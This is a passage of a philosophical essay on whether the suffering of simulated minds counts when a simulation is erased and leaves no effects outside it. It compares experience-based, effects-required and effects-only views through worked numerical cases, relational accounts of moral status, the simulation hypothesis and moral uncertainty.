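Moore's test cannot settle the dispute alone, because someone first has to decide what to isolate. Thomas Hurka's *value theory* (2014) describes a similar choice. On a strict account, a state's intrinsic goodness depends only on its non-relational properties. On a looser account, it is the share of the world's goodness located in that state, which can depend partly on the state's relations to other things. The effects-required view fits the looser account.

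The restatement has a drawback, however. The effects alone have a badness of 20, as in the case of the implanted memory, and the agony alone has a badness of 0, but together they come to 120, so the other 100 arises only from the combination. Moore allowed that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, but he kept the value of the parts fixed. When he argued that punishment might make a bad situation less bad, he still counted the criminal's pain as an evil. If the agony of the erased hour has a badness of 100 wherever it occurs, as Moore would say, the hour can come to zero only if erasing it contributes a good worth 100. People have offered reasons to think deserved punishment is good, but it is hard to think of a reason why a deletion would be good enough to make up for torture.

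### Status through relationships

Another reply is that moral status grows out of relationships. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, philosophers of technology who write about robots, each defend a version of this view. A dog that lives with a family, for example, gets a name and expensive surgery, while a pig that may be just as intelligent goes to slaughter. Both philosophers reject the usual procedure of first finding out what a being is like inside and then working out how to treat it, because nobody has a dependable way to check whether another being is conscious. Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that meeting another person places us under an ethical demand before we know what sort of being they are.

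A defender of the effects-required view could use this idea to argue that a mind in a sealed run has no moral status because it has no relationships with anyone outside. But whoever wrote the program, chose the victim and decided what should happen to her does have a relationship with her, one that gives them great power over her.

Having a relationship is also different from having effects on the real world. A nurse might talk every night with a simulated man in pain, then take a drug that makes her forget the conversation by morning. If the drug works perfectly, they have had a relationship without downstream effects. In contrast, a simulated crowd might lead an architect to move a fire exit even though nobody outside the simulation has ever met any of its members. Someone who thinks that relationships create moral status might care more about the man than about the crowd, but on the effects-required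 view, only the crowd's suffering counts of the two.

A more general worry is that people can lose their relationships. Langton (2007) asks whether a woman called Maria has value "in herself", which matters because otherwise her worth would depend on other people. Torturing a prisoner is no less wrong if everyone has forgotten him. A relational theorist can sensibly answer that the guard enters into a relationship with the prisoner by torturing him, but this answer applies equally to someone who tortures a simulated person.

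Someone might still object that nothing is good or bad unless somebody values it, and that nobody outside the sealed run values what happens in it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen use chess as a comparison. People made the rules, but whether a move is legal depends on the pieces and the board. Similarly, people's attitudes could be the source of all value, while the things they object to are bad because of their own features. People can object to agony wherever it occurs, including places they will never see. The simulated victim also has attitudes if she is conscious.

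The relational accounts therefore give the effects-required view little support. They are most useful when nobody can tell whether a machine feels anything, because they offer a reason to treat it decently without waiting for proof, but the dispute about the erased hour already assumes that the victim suffers.

### Deleting the evidence

The effects-required view may be coherent and still give bad answers. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 simulated tortures, each with *e* = 100. If it keeps the recordings, people will watch them, and each run will have *f* = 20 and *r* = 1. If it erases everything, *f* and *r* will both be zero.

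| View | Badness if kept | Badness if erased | Reduction from erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience-based | 120,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Effects-required | 120,000 | 0 | 120,000 |
| Effects-only | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

All three views give the agency some reason to erase the recordings, since erasing them would spare the people who would otherwise watch them. But on the effects-required view, erasing them does as much good as preventing all 1,000 tortures. On that view, the torturer in this case would remove the wrong by destroying the evidence, which ordinarily makes matters worse.

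The implications get stranger if someone has to choose halfway through. Suppose 500 tortures are over and 500 are still to come. If a technician stops the machine, the existing recordings will go to an archive where people will watch them. If she lets it finish, it will then erase everything. Stopping gives a total of 500 × 120 = 60,000 on both the experience-based and effects-required views. Finishing gives 100,000 on the experience-based view and 0 on the effects-required view. Someone who holds the effects-required view should therefore let the other 500 tortures go ahead. The effects-only view has the same implication, with totals of 10,000 for stopping and 0 for finishing.

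The defender can reply that deletion sometimes fails. If there is a 5% chance that all the recordings survive, the 1,000 runs have an expected badness of 6,000 on the effects-required view, which is a reason not to start them. But better deletion software would weaken that reason, and it is hard to believe that the case against torture depends on how well the software works.

A more promising reply is that the wrongness of an act is separate from the badness of its outcome. On this reply, the agency acted wrongly when it tortured people, and no later deletion can change that. Many people think an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody, such as driving drunk along an empty road. But driving drunk is wrong there because of the harm it might have done. If the agency knew that nothing would ever get out, the defender needs another explanation of why the torture was wrong, and the obvious one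 is that it hurt someone.

There is also a peculiar exception if an officer hears the screams and orders the deletion because he is ashamed. The suffering has then changed a decision in the real world, so it has a downstream effect. The total can fall to zero only if the officer is unmoved by the screams.

### A backup ten years later

Suppose the agency misses a backup tape. Ten years later an archivist finds it, reads the transcript of one torture and has nightmares about it. Nobody runs the simulation again, so the victim does not suffer again. On the experience-based view, the archivist's discovery adds only the badness of his own distress, 20, to the total. On the effects-required view it adds 120, because the victim's agony now has effects and counts in full. The effects-required view therefore implies that reading an old transcript would do as much harm as torturing someone who remembers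 it.

The defender has a good answer to the objection that an hour of agony cannot be unimportant for ten years and then become important. A woman whose baby, born in 1950, later became president gave birth to a future president, although nobody could have known it then. Likewise, if agony matters when it ever has effects, the agony on the tape mattered all along, and the archivist only caused the later effects that made this true.

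Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a case that might also help the defender. A rare stamp can lose the value its rarity gives it if the post office prints a few hundred million more, even though nobody has touched the stamp. Anyone who thinks rare stamps have final value already accepts that outside events can change such a value. But the stamp still exists after the printing, and collectors can then treat it differently, whereas the agony is already over. Velleman's unhappy marriages are a closer parallel because later events change the meaning of those past years, but he denied that this makes the bad moments any better while they last.

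Even if the answer avoids a contradiction, it does not help anyone who has to act at the time. A bystander who hears the victim scream cannot tell whether her pain matters without predicting what will happen in a storeroom ten years later. And if the archivist knows what the tape contains, he has about as strong a reason to burn it unread as he would have to prevent a torture.

### Which effects count

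The discussion so far has assumed that the erased runs have no effects, but a real computer always has some. By a principle the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Wiping one byte for each of a brain's 120 trillion synapses would therefore release at least about 3 millionths of a joule, and real machines release far more. If any physical effect outside the simulation is enough, the suffering in the deleted hour counts in full, and the effects-required view agrees in practice with the experience-based view about nearly every case. The only exception would be a computation that is exactly reversed, which could avoid leaving any such effect.

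A defender could again reply that calculating the weather would have produced just as much heat. This is only roughly true, because the power a chip draws varies slightly with the data it handles. Attackers have used such variations to recover secret keys. Simulating a scream might therefore change the power drawn in a small way that simulating a breakfast would not.

It would be more natural to count only effects on people's memories and decisions, but small physical differences can affect those too. Suppose the computer's fan runs a little faster during the torture, and the noise annoys an engineer next door, who goes to lunch five minutes early. If any altered decision is enough, the agony counts for 100 because the engineer left early.

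The defender could require that somebody learn about the suffering. That would exclude the fan and the heat, but also cases the defender probably wants to include. A man who was tortured and forgot it might flinch at a certain sound for the rest of his life without anyone knowing why. Requiring knowledge also returns the defender to the dilemma Tucker's argument creates. If knowledge of suffering matters because it distresses people or leads them to act better or worse, then the agony counts because of something else that counts.

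The defender may answer that many moral distinctions have vague boundaries. Nobody can say exactly how much risk makes an act reckless, and people still use the word. This is a fair answer to someone who demands a precise threshold. But with recklessness, people know what they are measuring and why it matters, and are unsure only where to draw the line. With causal reach, they would also have to decide whether one victim's lifelong memory reaches further than a million strangers' brief unease, and to decide that they would need to know why reach matters.

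Making reach a matter of degree removes the jump from 0 to 100, because a noisy fan might give *r* a value of only a millionth. But it doesn't explain the choice of scale, and, as with forgotten surgery, it makes agony count for almost nothing when its lasting effects are slight.

### The world above

Chalmers asked what our simulators may do to us. If our own world is a simulation, a defender of the view must say where suffering has to have effects in order to matter, and there are three possible answers.

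The defender could count only effects on the top-level world, but nobody knows whether ours is the top-level world. On this view, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that we live in a simulation that nobody outside it ever observes should reduce the expected badness of every pain by a fifth, including her own. A dentist who came across a good argument for the simulation hypothesis would have less reason to use an anaesthetic, and no reason at all if she later learned that nobody was observing the simulation.

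The defender can avoid this result by counting effects in the world where the sufferer lives, but then a simulated woman's pain also counts if it affects her later life in the simulation. So if a program tortures her for an hour, lets her live for ten simulated years and then deletes everything, the torture counts even though it leaves no trace outside. The defender can still dismiss the torture only if the program stops as soon as the torture does. It is hard to see why running the program for ten more years, or ten more minutes, should make the agony matter. Under this rule, the real world also loses its special importance, which was the point of the view.

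The defender could instead say that suffering matters only through its effects on the world of whoever is making the judgement. People in a simulation would then be right to care about each other's suffering, and people outside would be right to ignore it if it never affected them. This resembles ordinary partiality but goes further. Most people think they may do more for their own children than for strangers, but they usually grant that a stranger's pain is bad. The defender would also have to accept that beings who simulated us could torture us for fun and be right, from their standpoint, to think that our pain did not count.

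### Acting without knowing which view is right

Someone may find these problems serious and still be unsure which view is true. Suppose she gives the experience-based view a credence of 10% and the other two views 45% each. The 1,000 erased tortures have a badness of 100,000 on the experience-based view and 0 on the others, so their expected badness is 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000. One remembered torture has a badness of 20 on the effects-only view and 120 on the other two, so its expected badness is 75. In expectation, then, the erased tortures are as bad as about 133 remembered ones. If she also thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the simulated people are conscious, the expected badness of the erased tortures falls to 1,000.

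Philosophers disagree about whether such sums make sense. A badness of 100 on one moral theory may not equal a badness of 100 on another, since the verdicts of each theory could be put on any scale. Some conclude that people should act on the theory they find most likely. Others look for a case on which the theories agree and use it to fix a common scale.

The three views agree on some cases, such as the implanted memory, which has a badness of 20 on all of them. The calculation above uses that as its common scale. But someone could just as well set the scale by treating remembered torture as equally bad on all three views. She would then have to multiply every effects-only figure by six, so that remembered torture is also 120 on that view.

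The choice of scale can change what she should do. Suppose she can prevent the 1,000 erased tortures only by causing harm of 6,000 to people outside. On the original scale, she should prevent them, because 10,000 is more than 6,000. On the revised scale, the harm to people outside comes to 36,000 on the effects-only view, which raises its expected badness to 19,500, so she should let the tortures go ahead. She should also let them go ahead if she acts on the most likely theory, since preventing them does no good on either of the views she thinks more likely.

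If she can prevent the tortures without giving anything up, she doesn't need a common scale. The experience-based view gives her a strong reason to stop them, and the other two give her no reason to let them continue.
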